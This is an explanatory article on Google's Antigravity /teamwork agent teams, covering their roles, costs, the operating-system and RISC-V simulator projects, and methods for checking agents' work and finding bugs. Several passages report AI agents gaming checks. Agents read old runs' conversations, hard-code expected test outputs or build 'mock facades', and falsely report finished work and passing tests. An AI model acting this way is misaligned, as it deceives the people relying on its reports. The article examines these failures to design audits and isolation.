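# Bug finding and code improvement by Google's /teamwork agent teams

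## What /teamwork is and what Google reported in November 2026

/teamwork is a command in Antigravity, Google's environment for writing software with AI. When a user types the command and describes a task, Antigravity starts a team of AI agents that divide the work, check each other's results and continue for hours or days. Google released a first version, /teamwork-preview, to subscribers in May 2026. On 13 November 2026, Google Research published a collection of results from these teams in mathematics, chemistry and software. The software results include rewrites of an operating system's kernel and a video decoder. They follow projects from May and August in which agent teams built programs from scratch or made existing ones faster.

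### Antigravity and its agents

Google introduced Antigravity in November 2025 as a public preview, free for individuals. *The complete guide to Google Antigravity* (Copes, 2026) describes its three current forms: a desktop app for conversations with agents, without a code editor; a code editor with the agent in a side panel; and agy, a command-line program. The desktop app arrived with Antigravity 2.0 in May 2026, along with a kit for developers to build their own agents (The Next Web, *Antigravity turns into a full agentic development platform*). Google's tutorial describes the app as a "central command center" for starting and monitoring agents.

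An agent is a language model that works in a loop, taking an action, receiving the result and choosing the next action until the task is done or a person has to step in. A language model on its own can only answer with text, so Antigravity gives it tools to read and edit files, run commands, search the web and operate a browser. The model can be one of Google's Gemini models or Anthropic's Claude. The project's files stay on the user's computer, but Antigravity sends the prompts and relevant code to Google's or Anthropic's servers.

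Most requests need only one agent. Suppose a test for a running-pace app enters ten kilometres in fifty minutes and expects a pace of five minutes per kilometre. The app shows five and a half, so the test fails, and the developer asks an agent to fix the bug. The agent reads the test and the code that computes the pace, changes the faulty line and reruns the test, revising the code until the test passes. The developer then reviews the change and keeps or rejects it.

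As Copes describes it, an Antigravity agent ordinarily reads the project, plans, edits, runs the checks, loops back if they fail, and hands the work over for review. To make the review easier, the agents produce what Google calls Artifacts, such as task lists, plans, screenshots and browser recordings. A developer can read these instead of scrolling through a log of every command, and can comment on them while the agent keeps working.

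A real project may have thousands of tests like the one for the pace. These small programs check whether the code behaves as intended, and together they form the project's test suite. Running the whole suite after a repair can reveal whether the repair broke something elsewhere. But an agent can also make a failing test pass without repairing anything, by editing the test or writing the expected answer directly into the code. A developer would notice this within seconds in the pace example, but it could go unnoticed for a long time in an unsupervised run of several days. An agent team therefore needs checks that its own coders cannot alter.

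Long tasks are also limited by the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at one time. It has to hold the instructions, the files the agent has opened and the record of its earlier steps. Google (2026) noted in *Google Antigravity Built an OS*, its post on the first agent teams, that context windows fill up quickly on tasks of that size.

Part of the remedy is to divide the work among subagents. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do one part of a task, with its own instructions and its own context window. For example, a subagent can read a long error log and return a one-paragraph summary, so the agent that started it doesn't have to read the log itself. Subagents are a general feature of Antigravity and do not depend on /teamwork. *One prompt, four (sub)agents, and ninety seconds to get a working app* (2026), a developer's blog post from June, describes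 a small example.

/teamwork builds on the same feature. It starts a team of agents with different roles, including an orchestrator that divides up the task but writes no code. /teamwork is meant for what Google calls "fire-and-forget" work, where a person states the goal and comes back for the result, rather than "human-in-the-loop" work, where a person supervises and corrects the agents along the way. Google argued in May that earlier models had not been good enough to be left alone on a large project, and that Gemini 3.5 had begun to change this.

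### From the May preview to the November results

Google released /teamwork-preview on 19 May 2026, alongside Antigravity 2.0 and the model Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google's main demonstration was a small operating system that a team of agents had written from what the company described as a single prompt. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues called that description misleading the same week, because Google's instructions to the agents were many thousands of lines long.

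On 31 August, Google (2026) reported that teams running on a newer model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had solved seven open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, built a processor simulator and contributed speed improvements to open-source libraries. It also mentioned several recent updates to the team framework. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google was opening this new-generation model to developers, companies, scientists and consumers. Two days later, the model was rolling out to Antigravity users with an AI Pro subscription, according to Schoon (2026) in *Gemini 4 Argon is now rolling out to Google's Antigravity*.

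Vahab Mirrokni, a vice president at Google Research, wrote the November announcement, *Advancing science & engineering with Antigravity’s /teamwork*. It presents results in mathematics, chemistry, systems software (the layer that includes operating systems) and machine-learning engineering. He says that Google did all of this work "in collaboration with human experts" and is making the tools available outside the company. Because the agent teams worked with specialists who knew the problem, a customer who types the same command without such knowledge may get less out of it.

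Neither /teamwork nor /boost, a lighter option for everyday programming, was new when Google made its announcement. Customers had had access to /teamwork-preview since May, and in mid-October Fraga (2026), in *Google quer transformar uma única instrução em uma equipe inteira*, presented it to Brazilian readers as a way to program, translate websites and make 3D models. Some coverage still treated the announcement as the launch of both commands. Cornelißen (2026), in *Antigravity*, an article for the German IT site KIberblick, described them as new two days after the announcement.

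The evidence for /boost is less direct but still clear. Google's documentation page *Boost deep reasoning (/boost)* belongs to version 2.11.0 of Antigravity, and the menu beside it also lists /teamwork-preview. Version 2.11.0 must be older than 2.21.1, which came out on 7 October according to Releasebot's *Antigravity Updates & Release Notes* (2026). Agentpedia's *Deep dives and directories for AI coding tools* also lists a guide to /boost from 9 September.

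The multi-agent command introduced in November was /swarm, on the 9th, not /teamwork. The announcement on November 13 reported a wider set of results for /teamwork and /boost and made both available with the Gemini 4 models.

### The software cases

Google's reports from May, August and November describe these pieces of software work:

- In May a team wrote a basic operating system from scratch, good enough to play the 1993 game Doom on.
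- In August a team built a simulator for a RISC-V processor, a program that imitates the chip clock cycle by clock cycle (RISC-V is an open standard for processor instructions).
- Agents also sped up parts of Eigen, a widely used C++ library for linear algebra.
- They did the same for ParlayHash, a hash table (a structure for looking up data by key) that many processor threads can use at once.
- In November Google reported that a team had translated the remaining C++ code of Zircon, the kernel of Google's operating system Fuchsia, into Rust, a language that rules out many memory errors.
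- Another rewrite in Rust concerned libgav1, Google's decoder for the AV1 video format.
- A companion post on the Antigravity blog, to which Google Research links, deals with graphs of a trillion edges and with kernels for TPUs, Google's own AI chips (a kernel in this sense is a small program that does one heavy computation on the chip, and has nothing to do with an operating system's kernel).

The Eigen and ParlayHash changes went upstream into the official versions of the two projects, so their maintainers had to approve them. The reports of the other results come from Google, which sells the product.

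The list also doesn't show that agents steadily got better at cooperating, because the models changed along with Google's team framework over those months. The operating system was built with Gemini 3.5 Flash and the August work used Gemini 3.7 Flash, while Cornelißen names Gemini 4 Argon as the model behind both Rust rewrites. A better result in November may therefore owe more to the model than to the team. The model clearly matters a lot, since Google noted in May that Gemini 3.1 Pro had been unable to build the operating system.

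### Who can use it, and at what price

At first, in May, Google offered /teamwork-preview only to subscribers of its $200-a-month AI Ultra plan. Teams could use only Gemini models, although a single agent in Antigravity can also run on Claude. The team ran from the customer's computer, which had to stay awake until the work finished.

Google told subscribers to expect a team to use up their weekly quota within a couple of tasks, and perhaps halfway through the first. It recommended buying extra credits in advance. If a team ran out, the customer could buy more and type "Continue", and the team would resume where it had stopped.

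At Google's pay-as-you-go rates for developers, the operating system would have cost $916.92 with Gemini 3.5 Flash, more than the price of four and a half months of the Ultra subscription. Google warned that the bill would be "particularly hefty" with any other model.

On 4 June Varun Mohan, who works on Antigravity at Google, announced on X that the command was now open to all paid plans. Mohan (2026) warned that it "can consume lots of tokens", the short pieces of text by which AI companies measure and bill the use of a model. In *The /teamwork-preview slash command*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Desmack, an Ultra subscriber, reported being unable to find the command at first. Once it appeared, Desmack gave the team a complicated restructuring of code that runs language models. The team produced around fifty files of notes and used a lot of tokens, but did not finish the job. This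 is one user's experience with a version that was then about two weeks old, so it is weak evidence about the November version, but it is consistent with Google's and Mohan's warnings.

According to Cornelißen, people outside Google have been able to use /teamwork and /boost in Antigravity with the Gemini 4 models since November. Google did not state which subscription they need, and Cornelißen found neither command on Antigravity's pricing page. Presumably the rule from June still holds and any paid plan is enough.

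Antigravity as a whole is free within tight limits. The AI Pro and Ultra subscriptions have higher limits, and companies can buy access through Google Cloud from $30 per user per month. Google has also set aside 10,000 free places for university researchers, who can apply for six months on the highest tier. Anyone can use Deep Review, a related tool that checks documents, twice a week for free.

Google did not report what the November projects cost, in tokens or in money. A software company therefore can't use them to estimate whether an agent team could translate its old C++ code for less than its own engineers would cost. The $916.92 figure is a poor substitute because it is for a much smaller program and a cheaper, older model.

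Such a company would also have had to wait for Rewrite, the pattern Google used for large code migrations. A pattern is a ready-made way of organising the team, and the two examples of Rewrite are the Zircon and libgav1 projects. On 13 November, Rewrite was not yet open to customers, but Google described it as "soon to be available" and promised more patterns over the following weeks. It is unclear whether Rewrite has been released since.

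## How a team is organised: the operating system built from one prompt

In May 2026, Google explained how its agent teams work, using the operating system as the example. The task was to write a system that could run FreeDoom, a free counterpart of Doom. The system needed a kernel (the core program that allocates memory and processor time), a file system, and drivers for the screen and keyboard. Google built the team from ordinary Antigravity features such as subagents and scheduled tasks, and customers who typed /teamwork-preview got the same arrangement of agents.

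### Seven roles

Every agent in the team has one of seven roles, each with its own goal and limits. The keyboard driver, which passes key presses to programs, shows how the roles fit together. The details about the driver below are made up, but the division of labour is the one Google described.

The user's request goes to the Sentinel, which Google compares to a front-desk manager. The Sentinel puts the request into an orderly form, starts the Orchestrator and supervises the whole run. It does not write code, analyse logs or make technical decisions. The Orchestrator divides the request into milestones, such as a working keyboard, and starts other agents to reach them. Because these agents do the coding and building, the Orchestrator's context window can hold plans and reports instead of source code.

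For the keyboard, the Orchestrator would start an Explorer, which reads the requirements and the logs of earlier work and then writes a strategy. The strategy might cover which signals the keyboard sends and where in the system the driver belongs. The Explorer doesn't write code either. The Worker writes it, following the strategy, then builds the system and runs the tests.

The Reviewer, the Critic and the Auditor then look for errors in the Worker's code. The Reviewer checks the design, the unusual cases and the interface, meaning the agreed rules by which parts of a program call each other. For example, if the driver never sends the signal the game needs when a key is released, the Reviewer could see from the code that a player who starts walking will never stop. The Critic tries to break the program with hostile tests, such as simulating six keys held down at once, and looks for behaviour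 that the existing tests don't cover. The Auditor checks whether the work is genuine. For example, a driver could pass a test without reading the keyboard by playing back the key presses the test checks for.

Google calls the Worker "the actual coder", so the three checking agents presumably report faults to the Orchestrator, which starts a Worker to repair them. This separation helps because the Reviewer doesn't have the Worker's reasoning in its context window, so it is less likely to make the same assumptions. mcp.directory's *How 93 Agents Built an OS in 12 Hours* (2026) similarly argues that 93 copies of the same Worker would all have the same blind spots. But every agent that worked on the operating system ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash. If that model is wrong about how a certain keyboard works, the Worker and the agents that check it can all make the same mistake.

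### Handovers, restarts and the final audit

The Orchestrator's context window fills up as reports come in. It therefore counts the subagents it has started, and when it reaches a set limit it hands over to a successor:

1. It writes the complete state of its work into files.
2. It stops its own background tasks.
3. It starts a new Orchestrator with the same goals and permissions.
4. The new Orchestrator reads the files and continues, while the old one shuts down.

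The successor starts with a nearly empty window, so a project can in principle go on for as long as someone pays for it. mcp.directory argues that this is better than summarising a long conversation because nothing in the handover files gets lost. But the files are a kind of summary too, and the successor starts without anything the old Orchestrator left out of them. If the files don't explain why the team abandoned a design for the file system, for example, the new Orchestrator may well try it again.

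Agents in a team also use files to pass on strategies and progress. This probably explains many of the fifty or so files of notes that Desmack got from one run.

A subagent can also get stuck in an endless loop, hang while compiling or wait for input that never arrives, which could hold up the whole team. To prevent this, the subagents write to progress files, and a scheduled task regularly checks when those files last changed. If a file has gone too long without an update, the Sentinel stops and restarts the stuck agent.

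This works for agents that have gone quiet, but an agent can also be busy without making progress. In *Antigravity 2.0..... lackluster?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user reported that over about 425 steps, Gemini 3.5 Flash had opened files 160 times, written to them twice, and started over at least four times. One complaint is little evidence of how often this happens, but an agent in that state could keep updating its progress file and escape the check. The time limit is also a compromise, because a very short one would end agents that are waiting for a long compilation.

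The final audit is meant to catch faked results. Google noted that a language model given a task that is too hard may write the expected test outputs into the program or build a "mock facade", code that looks like the requested part from outside but doesn't do the work. So when the Orchestrator concludes that the team has reached every milestone, the Auditor must inspect the code before the Sentinel can tell the user that the project is finished. The Auditor uses static analysis, which means examining the code without running it.

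The audit looks for cheating and does not establish that the program is correct. A memory manager with an unintentional bug could pass, and the Reviewer and the Critic are responsible for finding that bug.

### What the run cost and what it produced

Building the operating system took 93 subagents, 15,314 calls to the model and more than 2.6 billion tokens, and cost $916.92 at list prices. It took 12 hours, according to Google's post on X, which mcp.directory quotes. On average, each subagent made about 165 calls and cost just under $10, each call cost about 6 cents, and the team made about 21 calls a minute. The subagents did very different jobs, so a Worker may have made many more calls than an Explorer.

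The low price per call depends on caching. A language model does not retain earlier calls, so each new call has to include the agent's instructions and the record of its work. The provider can store the part that hasn't changed and charge less to reuse it. Of the 2.6 billion tokens, only about 339 million were new input. The rest were cached text, the model's answers and its reasoning. mcp.directory estimates that the run would have cost four to five times as much without caching.

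It also divides the 339 million tokens by the number of calls, which gives about 22,000 tokens per call, and concludes that the agents worked with medium-sized contexts. That figure is probably far too low, because cached text also takes up room in the context window. Dividing all 2.6 billion tokens by the number of calls gives about 170,000. This somewhat overstates how much the model had to read, since it includes what the model wrote, but it helps explain why the agents needed successors.

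mcp.directory's argument that the agents mostly took turns is also mistaken. It points out that 15,314 calls of three seconds each would add up to roughly the length of the run. But the three seconds come from dividing the length of the run by the number of calls, so the result was bound to match. If a typical call actually took thirty seconds, about ten calls would have been in progress at any moment. The published totals can't settle how many of the 93 subagents worked at the same time.

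The finished system could run the game, but Google listed much that it lacked:

- floating-point arithmetic, the usual way for computers to calculate with fractions
- hardware acceleration, such as the use of a graphics chip
- complex multi-threading, where a program does several things at once
- sandboxing, which isolates programs so that a faulty or malicious one can't harm the others
- just-in-time compilation, the translation of code into machine instructions while a program is running
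- decoding of complex audio and video

Doom is a convenient demonstration because a game from 1993 doesn't need any of these. Google also admitted that the code was worse than what experienced developers would write.

Google also cautioned that the model might have reproduced code it had learned from existing examples, since many computer science students write a basic operating system during their degree and plenty of these are public. It therefore tried a task closer to research. It gave a team the paper on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. The team wrote the training code, trained a small version on Google's TPU chips and built an app for playing against it.

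This shows that the same organisation can handle a different kind of program. It is weaker evidence against copying, because programmers had also published many versions of AlphaZero. Google also had teams build a photo editor, a messaging app and a collaboration platform, which it described as usable starting points that fell short of commercial products.

### The build that copied from earlier runs

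The first time the agents completed the operating system, they finished suspiciously fast. Google discovered that they had been looking at conversations from past runs, which its developers had forgotten to clear. The company then added "anti-cheating measures and guardrails" and started a fresh run, which produced the operating system it presented to the public.

According to mcp.directory, the Auditor exists because of this incident, but Google did not say so. Google presented it as a remedy for hard-coded test results and mock facades. Inspecting finished code is a poor way to detect this kind of copying, because code from an old conversation may be complete and work. Deleting the conversations, or denying the agents access to them, addresses the cause directly.

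Reading earlier work is also normal for an agent. Google expects the Explorer to study previous logs, and a developer who restarts a failed task often wants the agent to continue from what is already there. AI Engineer (2026), a conference series for developers, summarises an example from a demonstration by two Google DeepMind employees. One of them, Ian Ballantyne, asked an agent in Antigravity to write a program from a specification. The first attempt produced errors, so he restarted and resubmitted the request. The agent then found generated files already in the project.

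Those files would have been a problem for Google because it wanted to show that agents could build an operating system from scratch, though a customer who needs a working program might be glad of them. Anyone assessing such a claim needs to know what the agents could read as well as what they wrote.

### Falsifiers and restricted access

In May, Google relied heavily on agents checking other agents. Its November account, as Cornelißen summarises it, puts more weight on automatic checks, which Google calls falsifiers. Several agents try out solutions in parallel, and the falsifier determines which attempts are kept. Google (2026) mentioned in its August report that it had updated the framework, so a team in November may not have had the same seven roles.

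The falsifier depends on the task. It can be a test suite for ordinary code or a simulator for hardware. For mathematics, it can be Lean 4, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. To measure speed, Google uses hardware counters, which are processor circuits that count events such as clock cycles. The word "falsifier" suits tests in particular, because a failed test normally reveals a fault, while a passed test only means that this test didn't find one.

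Each agent also receives only the files and tools it needs for its part of the task, to keep its context from drifting when a project lasts several days. For example, an agent writing the keyboard driver has little use for the file system's source code, which would only take up room in its context window.

The restriction can also prevent cheating. An agent can't rewrite a test it has no permission to change, which is important in the Zircon project. If the agents in May had had access only to the current project's files, they could not have read the old conversations.

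But some errors come from a mismatch between two parts of a program. For example, the keyboard driver and the game might use different codes for the space bar. An agent that can see only the driver may find nothing wrong, and an agent that can edit only the driver can't correct the game. Someone else has to test the parts together, and the Orchestrator has to give an agent access to the files it needs for the repair.

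### When an outside check is better than an agent's report

An agent's report that it has finished comes from the same model that wrote the code, so if the agent misunderstood the task, the report will probably contain the same misunderstanding. A test result instead depends on what the program does.

assay's *Agent Refactor Reporting* describes experiments on how often agents notice that finished work is incomplete. The researchers used refactored code, meaning code that someone has reorganised without intending to change what it does, from a real project called Oakridge. They removed one behavioural check from it and gave agents the result, together with the log of the session that had supposedly written and approved it. A hidden test failed until an agent restored the missing check.

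Agents restored the check in all 36 sessions where the refactoring had only moved code to new files and the old and new versions were side by side in the log. On a rewrite of 2,782 lines, they restored it in only 8 of 74 sessions across twelve models. The agents were in much the same position as Google's Reviewer, so a second agent reading the code may not be enough when a team rewrites a large program.

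In another case from the same project, agents restored the check in none of 11 sessions but declared the work complete in 10. The rules on which files they could edit made a correct repair impossible, so this result doesn't measure their ability. They should still have reported that something was missing. A team with restricted files needs agents that report such problems, and a way to detect the problems when agents don't report them.

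The hidden test was reliable because the researchers knew what they had removed. In a real project, nobody may have thought to write a test for the missing behaviour. If the running-pace app had only its one test, a program that always answered "five minutes per kilometre" would pass. Similarly, a successful game of Doom shows that many parts of an operating system work together, but not that the system is secure.

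Other falsifiers have different weaknesses. Lean can verify a proof for every case it covers, but a person still has to check that the formal statement is the one they wanted to prove. A simulator is only useful if it behaves enough like the real machine. Timings can vary with whatever else the computer is doing, so a small improvement may be due to chance, and someone has to repeat the measurement to check.

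Trying many solutions also makes it more likely that a faulty one will pass the tests. Suppose a test suite wrongly accepts 1% of faulty programs. If agents submit 100 independent faulty attempts, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A team that keeps whichever attempt passes therefore needs either a stricter test suite than a developer who checks a single program, or a second test that the agents could not use during the search.

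Some qualities, such as maintainability, have no good automatic check. mcp.directory quotes a Reddit user who complained that people would find the operating system's code unmanageable. A program can count lines and look for missing comments, but whether another developer could understand and maintain the code is largely a matter of judgement. A Reviewer's opinion is more useful here than a passing test, and an experienced person's opinion is better still.

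A clear check can also affect whether agents benefit from working together. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that shared their findings in a common folder with agents that worked independently. One task was to write the smallest possible program that recognises handwritten digits. Four communicating agents produced a 1,957-byte program with 99.4% accuracy, while the best of four independent agents needed 3,160 bytes and the best known human solution 2,461. File size and accuracy are easy to measure, so an agent could tell at once whether another agent's idea had helped.

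Park and colleagues found that independent agents may do better when computing power is limited or there is no clear measure of progress. Their agents had no assigned roles, so the experiment supports sharing results during a search but didn't test whether Google's seven roles are a good way to divide the work.

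## Finding bugs: the processor simulator and Google's other reports

Judging by Cornelißen's summary of the November announcement, Google named no bugs that its agent teams had found in existing programs and gave no count of them. The best documented case of bug finding is from August, when a team running on Gemini 3.7 Flash built a processor simulator. The bugs were in code that the team's agents had just written.

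### Why an out-of-order processor is hard to debug

Chip designers use simulators to try out a processor before it is manufactured. A simulator runs ordinary programs and should produce the same results as the chip. A cycle-accurate simulator should also match the chip's clock cycle count, so designers can use it to predict how fast programs will run.

The team's simulator imitates an out-of-order processor, which can start a later instruction while an earlier one is still waiting for data. Suppose a program loads a number from memory, adds one to it, and then multiplies two other numbers. The load might take a hundred cycles. A simple processor would wait for the load before doing either calculation, but an out-of-order processor does the multiplication in the meantime.

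The results must still match those of running the instructions in their original order, so the processor keeps finished results in a queue and makes them final in that order. Making an instruction's result final is called retiring the instruction. The processor also guesses which way the program will branch, continues along that path, and discards the work if the guess was wrong.

Registers, the small storage slots for numbers the processor is working on, complicate this further. A RISC-V program can refer to 32 ordinary registers by name, but an out-of-order processor typically has more physical registers than that and keeps a table of which one each name currently refers to. After a wrong guess, it has to restore the table to its earlier state.

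A simulator has to imitate all of this bookkeeping. If it fails to restore one entry in the table, a register ends up with the wrong number, and hundreds of cycles can pass before the program uses that number and something visibly fails.

### Lockstep comparison with Spike

To address this, the team ran its simulator in lockstep with Spike, the standard reference simulator for RISC-V. Spike is much simpler because it executes one instruction at a time, in program order, and doesn't predict how many cycles a real chip would take. Since Spike has no comparable clock, the comparison happens when the team's simulator retires an instruction. Spike then executes the same instruction, and a script checks whether both programs have the same values in their registers.

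An invented example shows why this helps. At cycle 1,000, the simulator puts 4,096 into register x5 instead of 4,104, the memory address of a table. The program soon saves the wrong address to memory and reuses x5 for something else. At cycle 1,350, it fetches the saved address and reads the wrong entry from the table. At cycle 1,400, it jumps to the address in that entry, which contains no code, and crashes.

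| Method | What an agent learns | What it still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Examining the crash | The program jumped to an impossible address at cycle 1,400 | Where the address came from, up to 400 cycles earlier |
| Running a test suite | One test program fails | Where in the run the error began |
| Reading the simulator's log | Every register value, including 4,096 at cycle 1,000 | Which of the many values is wrong |
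| Lockstep comparison | At cycle 1,000, x5 is 4,096 in the simulator and 4,104 in Spike | Why this instruction gave the wrong result |

By the time of the crash, x5 contains a different number, which may be correct. An agent that examines only the crash could easily blame the jump instruction and change working code.

The underlying error may occur before the first wrong result. For example, the simulator might have mispredicted a branch at cycle 985 and failed to restore its register table, which only affected x5 fifteen cycles later. But it is much easier for an agent to trace an error through fifteen cycles than through four hundred. A short mismatch report also takes up little of the agent's context window, while a log of every register during a long run could fill it many times over.

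Lockstep comparison also lets the agents measure progress. If the first mismatch moves from instruction 900 to instruction 50,000 after a repair, the repair probably worked, even if the program still crashes later. A test that only passes or fails would fail both times.

Some differences between the two simulators are legitimate. When a program reads the processor's cycle count, Spike will return a different number from a simulator that models the chip's timing. Timer interrupts, which regularly return control to the operating system, can also arrive at different instructions. The comparison has to allow for such differences, or the agents will waste time on errors that don't exist, but if it allows for too much, it will miss real errors.

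### Keeping Spike away from the agents

Because Spike is open source, the agents could have copied parts of its code into the new simulator, or had the new simulator call Spike and return its answers. The two programs would then have agreed because the script was comparing Spike with itself. To prevent this, Google isolated Spike so that the agents could check their work against it but could not copy it.

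A mismatch report still reveals a little, because an agent that knows x5 should contain 4,104 could hard-code that number at that point. Running programs the agents have not seen is a good way to catch such a repair, because the hard-coded number would be useless in them.

As with the operating system, the model may also have benefited from code it learned in training, which isolation can't remove. Spike and several out-of-order RISC-V processors have been public for years, and Rabanser and colleagues noted in May that memorised patterns can help even if a model copies nothing directly. Such help hardly matters to a chip designer who wants a working simulator of a similar processor, but an agent team might do worse on a company's secret design unlike anything in the training data.

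The comparison also has to run outside the agent's control. In *Antigravity bug* (2026), a post on Google's developer forum, a subscriber described an agent running on Gemini 3 Flash that reported finished work and passing tests when none of the new files existed on disk. The agent later wrote that it had been in a "simulated success loop", but a model's explanation of its own failure is not reliable evidence. A separate script that tried to run the missing program would have failed immediately.

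### Booting xv6

Google reported that the finished simulator boots xv6 to its shell, the program that accepts typed commands. xv6 is a small operating system that MIT wrote for teaching. To start it, a processor must support virtual memory, which gives each program its own set of addresses, and switch correctly between the operating system's code and ordinary programs.

Another processor project gives an idea of how much this adds. According to devtake, the company Verkor gave its agent system a 219-word specification for a small RISC-V processor and had a complete design, called VerCore, twelve hours later. Verkor also used Spike as the reference. VerCore executes instructions in order and has no virtual memory, so it could not run xv6. Verkor's task was harder in another respect, because its agents had to produce a physical chip layout, while Google's team wrote only software.

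Booting an operating system is a demanding test because one wrong value among a very large number of instructions can stop the boot. But it tests only the instructions that the system uses. xv6 uses almost no floating-point arithmetic, for example, so the simulator could have a serious floating-point bug and still reach the shell.

### What an average error of 0.71% can hide

Spike can't show whether the simulator's timing is right, because a simulator can compute every value correctly and still get the number of cycles wrong. To check the timing, Google compared the simulator with BOOM, an open-source out-of-order processor design from the University of California, Berkeley. The average error in the number of cycles was 0.71% on workloads the agents had not seen.

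Google calls BOOM's cycle counts "hardware ground truth", but they may not have come from a finished chip. Engineers usually run BOOM by simulating its hardware description exactly, which is slow, or by loading the design onto reprogrammable chips. Either method would give a sensible reference for cycle counts.

The unseen workloads matter because a cycle-accurate simulator has many settings, such as how long a memory access takes or how many instructions can wait in a queue. Agents can adjust these until the totals match on the programs they are using, even if the settings are wrong. A new program that uses memory differently would then expose the error.

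Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* that a startup's agents designed a processor called Frostbite with 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple in-order processor. On the 15 workloads without AI tuning, the figure was 3.83, about 17% lower. The startup had not yet made the chip, so these results also come from tests before manufacture. They measure efficiency rather than simulator accuracy, but the risk of tuning for known workloads is the same.

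Even on unseen workloads, an average can hide large errors. If nine programs each have an error of 0.1% and a tenth program has an error of 6.2%, the average is 0.71%. A designer whose customers mostly run programs like the tenth would get poor predictions from this simulator.

Errors can also cancel out within one program. Suppose the simulator counts 50,000 cycles too many for memory accesses and 50,000 too few for mispredicted branches. The total is right, but a designer using the simulator to choose between faster memory and better branch prediction could make the wrong choice. If Google also averaged the errors across programs without dropping their plus or minus signs, programs that ran too fast in the simulator would partly offset those that ran too slowly. Listing each program's error would answer most of these questions.

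How much this matters depends on the size of the differences that designers want to measure. *CHIA*, an announcement from the group behind the chip-design tools Chipyard and FireSim, gives an example that also uses BOOM. Agents made the design's slowest signal paths twice as fast, but it then completed about 3% fewer instructions per cycle. A simulator with a 0.71% error on every program could probably detect that loss, but one with a 6.2% error on the program being tested might not, unless it made the same error for both versions of the design.

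The same group also has language models write processor models for gem5, a widely used simulator, directly from BOOM's hardware description. An agent that can read the description doesn't have to infer the length of a queue from cycle counts. In principle, it could compare the gem5 model with BOOM cycle by cycle to find where the timing first differs, much as lockstep comparison with Spike finds the first wrong value. This approach needs a full description of the processor, which outsiders don't have for most commercial chips.

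### Other kinds of reference

A new RISC-V simulator is an unusually favourable case for finding bugs, because a trusted program, Spike, already gives the right result for each instruction. Most applications, such as a hotel's booking website, have no second version known to be correct that they can be checked against.

Sometimes an older version of the program can serve as the reference. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) describes how Google's security team replaced C code in giflib, a library for GIF images, with Rust. Differential fuzzing runs two programs on the same large set of automatically generated inputs and looks for differences in their behaviour. For example, a damaged image that the old library rejects and the new one accepts would be worth investigating.

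This works well for rewrites, but the old program may be wrong. If it misreads a rare kind of image, a correct new version will produce a mismatch, and an agent told to remove all mismatches will copy the bug, so someone has to decide which version is right. According to InfoQ, the giflib project also showed that AI translations need continued human oversight.

Agents can also use a written standard as a reference. Trail of Bits, a security company, lists bugs from an AI-assisted initiative covering 70 open-source codebases. One bug made go-jose, a library for signed and encrypted data, accept certain signatures made with weaker cryptography than the stated algorithm requires. Correctly signed messages would still have worked, so ordinary use would not have revealed the problem. An agent that knows the standard can create a signature that the library should reject and check whether it does.

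### Bugs that no program can serve as a reference for

When there is no reference to compare a program against, the easiest bugs to recognise are those that make it crash or corrupt its memory. An ordinary fuzzer looks for these by running the program on huge numbers of generated inputs. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two tools that Google regularly uses on V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript: Fuzzilli, a fuzzer that generates JavaScript programs, and BigSleep, a bug-finding system based on a language model.

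Over six months, BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities and Fuzzilli found 37, with an overlap of 25%. Groß cautions that this comparison tends to underestimate the overlap. In separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, it was about 60%. Even at 60%, many bugs could be found by only one of the two methods, and Groß recommends using both. BigSleep is not a /teamwork team, so its 45 vulnerabilities are evidence that language models can find bugs in heavily tested software, but not that /teamwork would find as many.

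Other serious bugs never cause a crash. Suppose the running-pace app stores each runner's history at a numbered web address, and anyone who changes the number can read another person's history. The app runs exactly as coded, and every page looks normal. GitHub's *How to scan for vulnerabilities* reports that the company's Taskflow Agent is very effective at finding flaws of this type, as well as ways to bypass a login and leaks of the tokens that identify a logged-in user.

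Whether the open history is a bug depends on what the developers intended. An app for sharing routes might make histories public on purpose. An agent can guess the access rules from the code and documentation, but if they aren't there, a person has to supply them. It would therefore help if customers who ask a /teamwork team to find bugs in an application listed who may see and change what.

People also notice faults that nobody thought to write a rule against. In an Anthropic experiment, groups of agents built games that ran at speeds unsuitable for humans and had interfaces that players could hardly understand. Anyone who tried to play would have noticed these problems within seconds, but the games would still have passed a test that only checked whether they started.

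### Checking findings and repeating the search

An agent that looks for bugs by reading code may be wrong about what it finds. According to InfoQ's *Google Mantis* (2026), Google developed Mantis, an open-source system for finding and repairing vulnerabilities, because AI code scanners reported so many flaws that did not exist. Mantis tries to validate and reproduce a vulnerability as well as fix it. Reproducing a bug means finding an input or a series of steps that triggers it, so a developer can confirm the bug without trusting the agent's reasoning. For example, the developer can change the number in the web address and see whether another runner's history opens.

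Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, built a similar series of checks. Some agents look for one class of attack each, and others try to disprove their findings. In the first version, a program checked that the list of findings had the right format, and a fresh agent then compared every finding with the source code. The later version also checks line numbers and function names automatically. These automatic checks can catch a report that names a nonexistent function, but they can't catch mistaken claims about real functions.

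The fresh agent does much the same job as the Reviewer in Google's May team, and the agents that look for attacks resemble the Critic. For a single "tricky bug", though, Google's documentation recommends /boost.

Checking the findings does not reveal the bugs that the agents missed. Cloudflare found that one run catches only about half the bugs that several runs find together, so an empty report from one run is weak evidence that a program is safe. Lockstep comparison gives a more definite result, because a run without mismatches means that every compared value agreed with Spike for that test program.

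Agents that coordinate their search may find different bugs from agents that work separately. PentesterLab (2026), a site that teaches security testing, summarises an experiment in which Anthropic gave 45 agents their own machines and a shared forum, and asked them to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents could specialise, share tools, review each other's findings and move to promising parts of the code. They found many vulnerabilities that separately assigned agents had missed, but the two groups' findings overlapped surprisingly little. This supports using a team for such a search in addition to separate agents.

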